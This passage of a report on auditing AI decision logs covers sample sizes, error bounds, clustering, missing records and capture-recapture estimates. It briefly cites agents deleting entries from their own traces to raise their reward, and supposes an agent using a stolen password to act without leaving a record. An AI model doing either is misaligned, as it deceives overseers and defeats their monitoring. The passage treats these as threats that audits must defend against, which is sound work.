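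Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which depends on the error rates in dispute. If the agency's critics think 1% of its decisions are wrong and its defenders think 0.5% are, a clean sample of 300 is about 4.5 times as likely under the defenders' rate, which is decent evidence for their side. If the dispute is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean sample is only 1.16 times as likely under the lower rate, so neither side has much reason to change its view.

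A random sample from a complete log has one advantage over a red-team test because its records come from the deployment itself. Test prompts may look nothing like real use, in which case a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

### When the sample isn't clean

A single error in 300 records raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To rule out an error rate of 1% while allowing for one error, an auditor needs to read about 473 records.

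The auditor might instead read more records after finding an error. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that auditors could double the sample and accept the control if they found no further deviations. Another firm rarely did this because it expected the larger sample to turn up more deviations. Doubling can be reasonable if the auditor counts every deviation in the full sample. One deviation in 120 records gives an upper bound of 3.9%, which is below a tolerable rate of 5%. Three deviations in the first 60 records and none in the next 60 give a bound of 6.3%, which is too high to accept the control.

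The choice of formula also matters. The Wald interval, the textbook interval for a proportion, takes the error rate in the sample and adds and subtracts a margin that depends on that rate. If the sample contains no errors, the margin is zero, and the formula implies that the system is certainly perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several intervals in simulations of AI systems that sort texts into categories. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, but with fewer than 50 observations and a very accurate system, the Wald interval sometimes contained it in 60% or fewer.

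Three alternatives (Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson) did much better. If the auditor re-reviews 1,000 random decisions and finds 50 errors, the Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, and she should report that range along with the 5%. If she finds no errors, she should report the upper bound, not just zero. The counting system that Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues built gives a 90% interval with every estimate, even when the sample contains no match.

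### Rare errors and the size of the log

Suppose that five of the year's 120,000 decisions were disastrous, such as refusals that led to a family losing its home. A random sample of 300 has a 1 in 400 chance of including any given decision, so the chance that it includes at least one of the five is 1 − (399/400)^5, or about 1.2%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 54,000 records.

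Random sampling is the wrong method here. She would do better to start from evictions, complaints and successful appeals and trace them back to the original decisions.

A random sample of 300 records can limit the possible error rate almost as tightly in a log of 120,000 decisions as in one of 3,000, because each draw's chance of hitting an error equals the error rate, whatever the log's size. If all 300 records are clean, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.93% for a log of 3,000 decisions, 0.99% for 120,000, and 0.99% for 12 million. The PCAOB accordingly tells auditors that the number of items has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

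The size of the log starts to matter when the auditor reads a large fraction of it. A sample of 30,000 is a quarter of the agency's log, and she has ruled out errors in that quarter by reading it. That lowers the number of wrong decisions that could remain from 12 to 10.

The number of people affected also depends on how many decisions the system makes. A 1% bound allows up to 30 wrong decisions out of 3,000, but up to 120,000 out of 12 million. A national agency that copies a small town's sample size gets the same percentage but may overlook errors affecting thousands of times as many people. To limit the *number* of wrong decisions, it has to set a lower tolerable rate and read more records.

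### Records that come in clusters

Everything so far assumes that the auditor draws each record independently. To save time, she might instead choose 10 of the agency's 200 caseworkers at random and read 30 records from each. Those 300 records would contain less information than 300 drawn independently. If one caseworker habitually accepts refusals without reading them, his thirtieth record adds little to the first twenty-nine. The careless caseworkers may also all be among the 190 she didn't choose.

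Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of records per caseworker, and *r* is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variation in results that lies between caseworkers. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Dividing 300 by 3.9 gives an effective sample size of about 77.

The 300 records are worth 300 independent ones if *r* is 0, meaning caseworkers don't differ, and only ten if *r* is 1, meaning all of a caseworker's records come out the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard correction for clustered test questions as a "sliding scale" between these extremes. Most real values of *r* lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the range is wide. At 0.20, the auditor's 300 records would be worth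 about 44 independent ones.

The remedy is to spread the sample across more caseworkers. If she reads three records from each of 100 caseworkers, the design effect at *r* = 0.1 falls to 1.2, and the sample is as informative as 250 independent records. A simple random draw from the whole log also avoids the problem, at least for claims about that year's decisions, because it doesn't exclude 190 caseworkers in advance, though it may include several records from one caseworker.

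Clustering also raises the upper bound when the sample contains no errors. Using the effective sample size of 77 in the formula gives 3.8%, but Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate and wasn't designed for that formula. A more principled method, a beta-binomial model in which each caseworker has a separate error rate, gives about 2.2% with the same *r*. Both figures are more than double the 1.0% that the auditor would report if she ignored the clusters.

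The auditor can't estimate *r* from a sample with no errors, because the ten caseworkers' error rates don't differ in it. She has to take a value from earlier audits or assume a cautious one, and she should say which she did.

With only a few clusters, even the effective sample size is too large. Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and *r* was about 0.1. In samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each, Agresti-Coull intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Correcting for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. With ten caseworkers, that correction would reduce the effective sample from 77 records to about 58.

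### Choosing the sampling unit

The right sampling unit depends on the claim. Sampling individual decisions works for a claim about decisions but not for one about applicants, because someone who submits her application three times has three chances to enter the sample.

The problem is worse for AI agents, which may call outside tools hundreds of times in one session. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 sessions for the agency, making five tool calls in each of 900 sessions and 200 in each of the other 100. The long sessions are 10% of the total but account for 82% of the calls. If 2% of short sessions and 20% of long ones fail, the overall failure rate is 3.8%. But an auditor who draws tool calls at random and checks how each one's session ended will find failures about 17% of the time, because most calls come from long sessions.

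She can correct for this by weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session, if the log links calls to sessions. Some logs don't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that its sample of nearly a million separate tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row.

A low error rate per call can also make an agent look safer than it is. If one call in 1,000 goes wrong and failures are independent, a session of 200 calls has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

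Developers sometimes mix up units in their own reports. Kaur cites the document that accompanied Anthropic's Claude 2 model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers could calculate a failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users. Similarly, Kaur argues that a human tester who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each one to the last, has run one trial, and that counting it as a hundred makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

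### Sampling overrides separately

Caseworkers overrode 2% of the model's recommendations, so a random sample of 300 decisions will contain about six overrides, usually between two and eleven. That is too few to learn much about overrides. Even if all six were justified, up to 39% of the year's 2,400 overrides could still have been mistakes.

The auditor could read 3,000 random records to get about 60 overrides. She can get more overrides while reading far fewer records if she stratifies, which means dividing the log into groups and sampling each group separately. She might draw 150 of the 2,400 overridden recommendations and 150 of the 117,600 accepted ones. Suppose re-review finds that the model was wrong in 90 of the overridden cases (60%) and 3 of the accepted ones (2%).

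She can't simply add these up. The raw total is 93 errors in 300 records, or 31%, but half of her sample comes from a group that makes up only 2% of the log. Each result applies only to the group it came from, so IAASA tells auditors to project each group separately before combining them:

(0.02 × 60%) + (0.98 × 2%) = 3.2%

That comes to about 3,800 wrong recommendations, of which caseworkers accepted some 2,350.

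An even split estimates the overall error rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample of 300, with a standard error of 1.12 percentage points instead of 1.01, because it leaves only 150 records for the accepted decisions, where nearly all of the uncertainty lies. A draw of 60 overridden and 240 accepted decisions would reduce the standard error to 0.89 points and still provide ten times as many overrides as a simple random sample. These figures depend on the invented error rates, but an auditor can run the same comparison with rates from a small pilot sample before choosing a design.

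### Targeting risky decisions

If the auditor has good reason to expect errors in certain records, such as applications from people with irregular incomes or recommendations the model scored as borderline, reading those first is a sensible way to find failures. How she chose the records determines whether she can also use the results to estimate the overall error rate.

Suppose a risk score flags 6,000 of the 120,000 decisions. She draws 200 of these at random and finds 40 errors, then draws 100 of the other 114,000 and finds one. About 14% of the sampled decisions are wrong, but each flagged decision in the sample stands for 30 in the log, and each unflagged one stands for 1,140. The 40 flagged errors therefore represent 1,200 wrong decisions and the one unflagged error represents 1,140, for a total of 2,340, or just under 2% of the log.

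The single unflagged error contributes almost half of the estimate. If her sample had happened not to include it, she would have estimated 1% instead of 2%. Weighting removes the bias from a targeted sample, but the estimate can be unstable if the risk score misses many errors and she reads few records outside the flagged group.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) refines this approach for companies that can check only a few of a model's outputs. The method divides the outputs into groups and, within each group, is more likely to select those that a score suggests may be wrong. It then weights each result to correct for the unequal chances of selection. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the model misclassified about 1% of images, 100 images chosen this way gave an error estimate about as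 precise as 900 chosen at random.

The gains are often much smaller. With 50 records from a breast cancer dataset, targeting by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while combining the score with groups made the sample as useful as a random one about 1.65 times as large. On another set of digits, targeting by score alone beat the combined method. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that a badly misleading score can cancel the combined method's advantage, and an auditor may not know how good her score is until she has checked some records.

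All of this requires that every record have some chance of selection and that the auditor know what that chance is. If the agency's software sends only flagged cases for audit, no weighting can recover the error rate among the others. Nor can weighting recover the agency's overall error rate from 300 files that a worried caseworker has put aside over the year. If 60 of them are wrong, the auditor knows that the agency made at least 60 wrong decisions, but not whether the total is 60 or 6,000. She should still read these files, because they may show her what is going wrong, but keep them out of the random sample and report the two results separately.

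## Decisions that never reached the log

A sample from a log cannot reveal decisions missing from that log, such as the 6,000 that the agency's overnight service wrote to a different server.

According to the PCAOB, a financial auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and should select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, she can look for unrecorded purchases by checking the company's later payments, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. For the benefits agency, the equivalent source is a record that a decision leaves outside the log, such as a letter, a payment or an appeal.

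The same limit applies to AI agents. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, quotes a draft internet standard, which says that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

### How records go missing

A crash can destroy the records of decisions that have already taken effect. Because writing to disk is slow, some databases have a setting that confirms a write before it reaches the disk. Shaw tested this setting in a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. Shaw killed the database in five runs and lost the records of seven decisions that the client software had already received, at least one in each run. The system linked its records in a hash chain, which makes later alterations detectable, but every chain still passed its check because the remaining records still linked correctly after the newest ones were lost.

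Timeouts are another cause. In the same system, the agent's software waits two seconds for an answer, and if none comes, it either blocks the tool call or lets it run. The default is to let it run and note in a local file that the call went ahead without a decision, a record that a less careful system wouldn't keep. The benefits agency might also have a fallback rule, written years ago and never connected to the log, that applies a simple income threshold when the model doesn't respond.

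Some logging software discards records when it is busy. Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to enforce access rules, holds its decision logs in a memory buffer and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. Shaw also cites the developers of a gateway for language models, who reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in production. Filters also keep decisions out of the log. An engineer may save storage by logging only refusals, or may drop any record that contains a bank account number.

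A log can also hold one record for many actions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an AI agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. Theodoro predicted that the agent would take 5% to 30% of its actions through this tool, but it took 86% of them that way, and the logs showed each script as a single call. If an agent at the benefits agency closed 400 cases with one script, the log might show one action.

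An agent may be able to reach a tool without going through the logging software, for example through a direct connection to the payments database. Agents can also remove records. Theodoro cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and sometimes without being asked when the deletion raised their reward.

Most of these causes affect particular times or particular kinds of decision. A system is also likely to behave unusually during crashes, busy periods and fallbacks, so the auditor shouldn't assume that the missing decisions are as good as the ones she can read. If she knows how many are missing, she can at least work out the worst case. Suppose a clean sample of 300 limits the error rate among the 114,000 logged decisions to 1%, or 1,140 errors. All 6,000 missing decisions could be wrong, so the limit for the whole year is 7,140 errors, or 6%. Reading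 more records can't bring that limit below 5%, because the missing decisions make up 5% of the year's total.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Some records are missing because a designer chose not to keep them. Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and pastes the text into the department's records system. When he closes the window, the draft disappears. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group that opposes police use of such tools, published an investigation quoting an Axon product manager, who confirmed that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it doesn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

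The difference between the draft and the final report is the override. Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the officer corrected ten errors or none, or whether a false statement came from him or the software. Draft One has an audit log, but EFF found that it records only whether an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. A department could have a complete and unaltered log of this kind and still not know how often the drafts were wrong.

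Even a list of the affected reports can be hard to get. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Axon was tracking which reports used the product, and it exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to find them. If a customer says that no list exists, an auditor should also ask the supplier.

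California now requires police to keep more records of AI-drafted reports under SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 524*. The law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report. The law defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency can't comply by saving a version that the officer has already corrected. Utah passed a law in the same year that, by EFF's account, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that he checked the report. These would help an auditor find reports drafted with AI but wouldn't show what the officer changed.

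SB 524 still leaves gaps. If an officer dislikes the first draft and generates a second, the agency has to keep only the first. The duty applies only when an officer uses AI to create an official report. If he rejects the draft and writes the report himself, the agency arguably has no duty to keep anything, even though a draft too poor to use would be especially informative about the software.

### Testing whether a log is complete

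The easiest test for missing records is to look for gaps in the sequence numbers. If the agency's software numbers every application before the model processes it, and the log skips from 4,017 to 4,019, the record for 4,018 is probably missing. A computer can check the whole log in seconds.

But the test works only if the software assigns the number before the record can get lost. Many databases assign it when they store the record, so a decision that never arrives leaves no gap. A crash that destroys the last 200 records also leaves no gap, because the numbers just end earlier. The overnight service takes no numbers from the sequence, so the test can't detect its missing decisions. The test can also raise false alarms, because some databases skip a number when a write fails and the software tries again.

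A better test compares the log with a count from another source. Suppose the contractor that prints the agency's decision letters billed it for 120,000 letters in one year. The log has 114,000 records for that year, so about 6,000 decisions seem to lack one. The auditor should compare the figures by week, office and outcome, because errors can cancel out in a yearly total. For example, 6,000 additional duplicate records would bring the log's total to 120,000 and hide the gap.

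The second count has to be independent of the log. If the mailing software takes its list of letters from the log, the totals will agree no matter how many decisions are missing. The count also has to include the kind of decision being checked. Even a carefully checked payments ledger can't reveal missing refusals, because refused applicants receive no payment.

Tracing individual outcomes back to the log takes more work and provides stronger evidence. The auditor draws 300 letters at random from the contractor's list and looks for the decision record for each. Duplicate records can't offset missing ones in this test. When a record is missing, she has the applicant's name and can try to reconstruct the decision from other files.

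A missing record counts as a deviation, so if she finds records for all 300 letters, the upper bound on the share of letters without one is about 1%. If 5% of letters lacked a record, her chance of finding all 300 would be about one in five million.

She should also check whether the log records the decisions behind any successful appeals, complaints and press reports she learns of, because a single missing decision shows that the log is incomplete.

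Shaw used an exhaustive version of this test. The client software kept its own list of every request it made and every answer it received, each with a unique identifier, and a checking program compared the whole list with the log. The seven lost decisions were found only because of that list.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Because a fatal crash is a known outcome, it should be traceable to a record. On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, beside their parked car in Key Largo, Florida. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured. The driver had looked away to find a phone he had dropped.

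*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a *Washington Post* article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, including what its cameras had detected before the crash. After the servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. In 2024, their lawyers recovered the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker working for them examined a forensic copy of its contents and within minutes found the data, which the car had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla later said in court that it had had the data on its servers all along, but according to testimony from its Autopilot team, someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in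 the central database.

Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately failed to produce the data, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable for the crash and responsible for $243 million in damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in a federal appeals court, where the Chamber filed a brief in July opposing the verdict.

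Unlike the agency's overnight decisions, this record did reach a central store, but sampling the snapshots that Tesla could find would not have revealed that it was missing. To learn how often snapshots go missing, a regulator could take a list of serious crashes from police files and ask Tesla for the snapshot of each one.

The two copies were also not fully independent, because the car marked the second for deletion once the first was on the servers. The second survived partly because the police had the computer and nothing had yet overwritten the data.

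### Estimating what two sources both missed

Tracing works best from a source that contains every decision. When every available source has gaps, a method called *capture-recapture* can estimate how many decisions are missing from two incomplete logs. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

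Suppose an AI agent updates case files for the benefits agency. Its own log contains 900 actions, the log of the server that received its requests contains 600, and an auditor finds 540 actions in both.

| | In the server's log | Not in the server's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 540 | 360 |
| Not in the agent's log | 60 | ? |

The agent's log contains 540 of the 600 actions in the server's log, or 90%. If it caught 90% of those actions, it presumably caught about 90% of all actions, so its 900 records suggest a total of about 1,000:

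total = 900 × 600 / 540 = 1,000

The two logs together contain 900 + 600 − 540 = 960 different actions, which leaves about 40 of the estimated 1,000 in neither. A standard 95% interval for the total is 983 to 1,017, which means between 23 and 57 actions are in neither log.

This assumes that the two logs miss actions independently. Suppose they share a storage system, and the agent carried out 200 more actions while that system was down. The true total is now 1,200, but the auditor still counts 900, 600 and 540, so her estimate remains 1,000, with the same narrow interval.

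Matching errors can bias the estimate in the other direction. If she fails to match 30 of the 540 pairs, perhaps because the two logs use different case numbers, the overlap falls to 510 and the estimate rises to about 1,059.

### A trial on AI agents' logs

Theodoro's study, from November 2026, tested how well capture-recapture can count the actions missing from every log of an AI agent. The main experiment used a test system that lost records by itself, without simulated losses. Two programs replayed recorded sessions in which AI agents had worked through tickets. The programs shared no counter. Another program carried out the actions and kept a ledger, which provided the true count but was hidden from the estimation method. The method used three incomplete sources:

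- traces, in which the two programs reported their own calls
- access logs from the servers that received the calls
- the end state, meaning the data and outgoing messages that existed when the run was over

The traces and the access logs each passed through a relay. In the main condition, the experimenter's software killed both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, the traces missed 19% of actions and the access logs missed 30%. The outage didn't affect the end state, but about 40% of actions weren't visible there because later actions had overwritten or undone them. A run had about 330 actions, and on average 7% of them were missing from the traces, the access logs and the end state.

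Because the relays failed together, Theodoro combined the traces and the access logs into one list and used the end state as the second. The estimate used the same formula as the example with 900 and 600 actions. The interval was wider than the standard one to allow for the loss of many records at once.

The target, set in advance, was for the interval to contain the true count in at least 90% of runs, with some allowance for chance. Of the 300 planned runs, 277 passed a set of technical checks, and the interval contained the true count in 269 of those (97%), so the method met the target. The estimate was typically off by about 4 actions, while simply counting the different actions in all three sources typically gave a total 22 too low.

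Counting the other 23 runs as failures gives the less favourable figure of 269 out of 300, or 90%. Its range of 86% to 93% is too uncertain to show that the method meets the target. This figure is probably too harsh, because most of the excluded runs took place when the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery, and 20 of them left full records. The interval contained the true count in 19 of those 20, which would bring the total to 288 out of 300. But Theodoro calculated this total after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the two figures planned in advance.

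All 277 runs came from one test system with one outage pattern. They also reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so they may contain less information than the same number of independent runs would.

The method depended heavily on the end state. When it used only the traces and the access logs, its interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and its estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their overlap was a poor basis for estimating how many actions both had missed.

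### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro started from complete logs of AI agents at work and simulated the loss of records. The method did well under ideal conditions but failed when the logs departed from them:

| What went wrong | Intervals that contained the true count | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Records matched by what the action did, in office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
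| The same, in computer infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose individual actions no log listed | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| All the records of a script lost together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| 20% more loss among actions that the end state couldn't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| 12 consecutive actions lost together | 55.9% | 95.2%, after widening the interval |

The 89.3% figure is just below the 90% target. The method passed this test at first, with 94.0%, but failed when Theodoro repeated the simulation with 30 new sets of random losses. Exact identifiers solved the problem in both kinds of task, but they have to be reliable. When 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicates, only 9.4% of intervals contained the true count.

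Nothing in the estimates revealed these failures. With 20% more loss among the actions that the end state couldn't show, fewer than one in five intervals contained the true count, yet the intervals were hardly wider than before. A larger bias was easier to notice because the intervals became much wider. With 80% more loss, their average width grew from 39 actions to 1,903, and about 91% of them contained the true count.

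Sequence numbers have different weaknesses. In the same simulations, a counter at the gateway that handled the agents' calls worked well when records disappeared one by one, even if some kinds of action lost more records than others. But the intervals calculated from it never contained the true count when records disappeared in blocks of 12, and almost never did when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway.

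From all five studies, Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on capture-recapture:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, its last number is the total and nobody needs an estimate.
2. The auditor can match records exactly, ideally with an identifier that the AI model can't change.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it took, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
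4. One source is of a different kind from the logs, as the end state was.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that source as all the others.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

The main experiment met all six conditions but didn't test them separately. The estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold, so an auditor has to check them by studying how the organisation built its systems.

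The condition about visibility is probably the hardest to check. Suppose the benefits agency uses its payments ledger as the different kind of source, and its logs fail overnight, when the software processes mostly refusals. The lost decisions will be much less visible in the ledger than the rest, so the estimate will be too low. In Theodoro's main experiment, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the condition held on average. But that comparison required the experiment's own ledger with the true count, which no auditor would have.

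### Records that are "complete by construction"

Another approach is to build a system that can't act without creating a record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design for controlling what AI agents do inside a company. One component rules on each action an agent proposes and records the decision. The parts that enforce the decision, for example on the network or in the company's data, then add to the record whether they carried it out. Tallam calls these records "complete by construction", meaning that their completeness depends on the design rather than on each programmer's diligence.

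This would be an improvement on separate logs from separate teams, since any team might forget to record something. Each record also contains the identifiers of related records, so an auditor who has one can tell if another is missing. But Tallam argues for the guarantee from the structure of the design and doesn't formally prove it. Tests so far cover only the core of the system, and the whole system has yet to be tested with live agents.

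Shaw's experiments are better evidence that such a guarantee can survive failures. By default, the system stores each decision safely on disk before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. In 70 runs, most with a fault such as a killed database, a broken network connection or full storage, the client software made 155,946 requests, and every decision it received had a record.

The extra work slows the system down. On a laptop, the system could reliably handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer. The benefits agency makes 120,000 decisions a year, or about one every four minutes, which is far below that limit. The limit might be a problem for a company with thousands of busy agents.

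A log of this kind can contain decisions that never took effect, so an auditor can't assume that every recorded approval led to an action. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer but still had a decision in the log. Another 4,548 received an answer only after the two-second limit, when an agent's software would normally have given up. An auditor who compares totals also needs to exclude these extra records, because they could offset missing ones in the count.

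Both designs guarantee records only for actions that pass through them. Shaw explicitly assumes that every action does, and Tallam's limits on what an agent can do apply to actions taken through the architecture. If an agent at the benefits agency obtained a password for the payments database, it could approve a payment without leaving a record in such a log. Either design would give the agency less reason to worry about crashes, but the agency's auditor would still need to trace letters and payments back to the log to find decisions that bypassed it.

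## The period the records cover

Organisations delete old records, so a log that once held every decision may be missing many of them by the time of an audit. The auditor therefore has to distinguish between the period the claim is about, the period the surviving records cover, and the date of the audit.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to show that its system made sound decisions from January to December. It deletes decision records after six months, the shortest retention period the EU's AI Act allows. An auditor who arrives in early January finds only the records from July to December, about 60,000 of the year's 120,000. If she draws 300 of them at random and finds no errors, she can put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate for those six months. Her report should say that this result doesn't cover January to June. If the agency is audited only in January, the decisions from the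 first half of each year will never be checked.

Deletion continues while she works. If she draws her sample in January but doesn't open the files until March, the records from July and August will be gone. The agency should copy the sampled records on the day she draws them. It may also have kept some older files because the applicants appealed. Those are worth reading, but they don't represent the first half of the year, because appealed cases aren't typical.

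An audit can also come too early. Suppose appeals take about four months. In early January, the auditor can see the results of appeals against the July and August refusals, but hardly any for December. December will look better than July even if the model was equally bad in both months. To compare months fairly, she could count only appeals that succeeded within four months and leave out more recent decisions. If records are kept for six months, only July and August would then have both surviving records and known outcomes.

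The easiest remedy is to draw the sample throughout the year. If the auditor copies 25 random records a month, she will have 300 by the end of December, even if the agency deletes everything else on schedule. She and the agency still need a lawful reason to keep them, but keeping 300 files is easier to justify than keeping 120,000. Two visits, one at the end of June and one in early January, would also cover the whole year.

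### Testing part of a year

Financial auditors often test a control in the autumn and then have to decide what they can claim about December. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors who rely on a control need evidence that it worked during the entire period of reliance. How much more evidence they need after the autumn test depends on how many months remain, what they have found so far and how heavily they rely on the control. If the control has changed significantly since the test, they should get evidence about the new version.

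A claim about a single date can rest on records from a shorter period. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers opinions on a company's controls as of a particular date, allows evidence from less than the full year. Suppose that in September the agency introduced a better way of checking files. By December an auditor might have enough evidence that the new check works, without testing the one it replaced. She couldn't use that evidence to claim that caseworkers had checked files properly all year.

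The PCAOB also accepts that asking staff may be enough to cover the remaining months when the risk is low. That is a poor method for an AI system, because the supplier may have updated the model without the staff noticing. The auditor should get the supplier's change notices, compare the versions and settings in the log, and read some records from the remaining months.

Suppose she finds no errors in 300 records from January to September, or in another 20 from October to December. On their own, the 20 records only put an upper limit of 14% on the error rate for the last three months. If the rate had jumped to 10%, she would have had an 88% chance of seeing at least one error, but if it had risen to 3%, only a 46% chance. A small extra sample can detect a large increase in errors but easily miss a modest one. To extend the 1% limit from the first 300 records to December, she has to rely mostly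 on evidence that nothing relevant changed.

### A new model in October

Now suppose the agency replaces its model on 1 October. An auditor reads 60 records spread evenly over the year and finds no errors, which gives an upper bound of 4.9%. That is a fair statement about the year's decisions as a whole, but 45 of the records come from a model the agency no longer uses. Only 15 come from the new one, and for those the formula gives:

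1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

If the old model made no errors and the new one is wrong 15% of the time, the error rate for the whole year is 3.75%, so the auditor would be right to report that it is below 5%. Her sample of 60 would have had about a 9% chance of containing no errors. With the new model, the agency would be making about 1,500 wrong decisions a month.

She should sort the records by model version before counting anything. For a 5% limit on the new model, she needs 59 clean records from October to December, 44 more than she has. She also needs to know that the version field is reliable. If the supplier updates the model but keeps the product name, and the log stores only the name, all 60 records will appear to come from one model.

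### Changes to the rest of the system

The agency can also change how the system behaves without replacing the model.

If the model is a language model, rewording its *prompt*, the standing instructions it receives with every application, could affect any of its recommendations. The auditor should treat a new prompt like a new model unless someone has tested the old and new prompts on the same applications and found little difference in the recommendations.

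A new *threshold* is easier to deal with. Suppose the model gives each application a risk score and recommends refusal at 70 or above, and the agency lowers that threshold to 60. Only applications that score between 60 and 70 get a different recommendation. If the log stores the scores, the auditor can pick out the old applications in that band and judge whether refusing them would have been right. The other old records are still good evidence about the model's recommendations.

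The applicants may change too. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of employees and 10% of self-employed people. If self-employed people make up 5% of applicants, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If the agency opens the scheme to more of them and their share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 4.4%, even though the model treats each applicant as before. The auditor can correct for this by reweighting the old records to match the new mix of applicants, as long as the log identifies the two groups and she has read enough records from each.

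If the agency moves the work to a different team of caseworkers, the old records are still evidence about the model, but they don't show whether the new team opens the file before accepting a refusal.

If an auditor starts a new period at every change, each period soon has too few records. Four evenly spaced changes split a clean sample of 60 into five samples of 12, each with an upper bound of 22%. The auditor has to judge which changes could plausibly have affected what she is testing, and she should list those she decided to ignore.

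### Hours and seasons

A sample can cover every month of the year and still miss the times of day when decisions go wrong. Suppose caseworkers have to clear their queue by five o'clock, and in the last hour they accept most recommendations within seconds. An auditor who takes records only from between nine and ten each morning will miss this, even after a year of daily samples. A sample can also miss a season. If many people with irregular incomes apply when the tourist season ends in October, a sample from the spring will contain few of these applications, which are among the hardest to decide.

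There is some evidence that a language model's own performance varies with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift in the 6,930 answers, but they found daily and weekly rhythms, which they estimate explain about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages. Together, the rhythms made performance vary by 14 percentage points between the best and worst times. They suspect that the provider saves computing power when its servers are busy, but they didn't test this.

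The rhythms may be mostly noise. Scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 (0.26² / 10) even if the model's performance never changed. The published figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so a rhythm is unlikely to explain a fifth of it. The analysis also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Chance alone would produce four or five significant results, and Tschisgale and Wulff found six. In a much smaller check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average results on a data analysis task were fairly stable over five days, including a weekend.

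Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread their measurements evenly over whole weeks, which is sensible for anyone who sends test questions to a model, whether or not the rhythms are real. An auditor with a full year's log can instead draw at random from all of it, and busy hours and seasons will appear in proportion to the number of decisions made in them.

### Predicting a new model from old conversations

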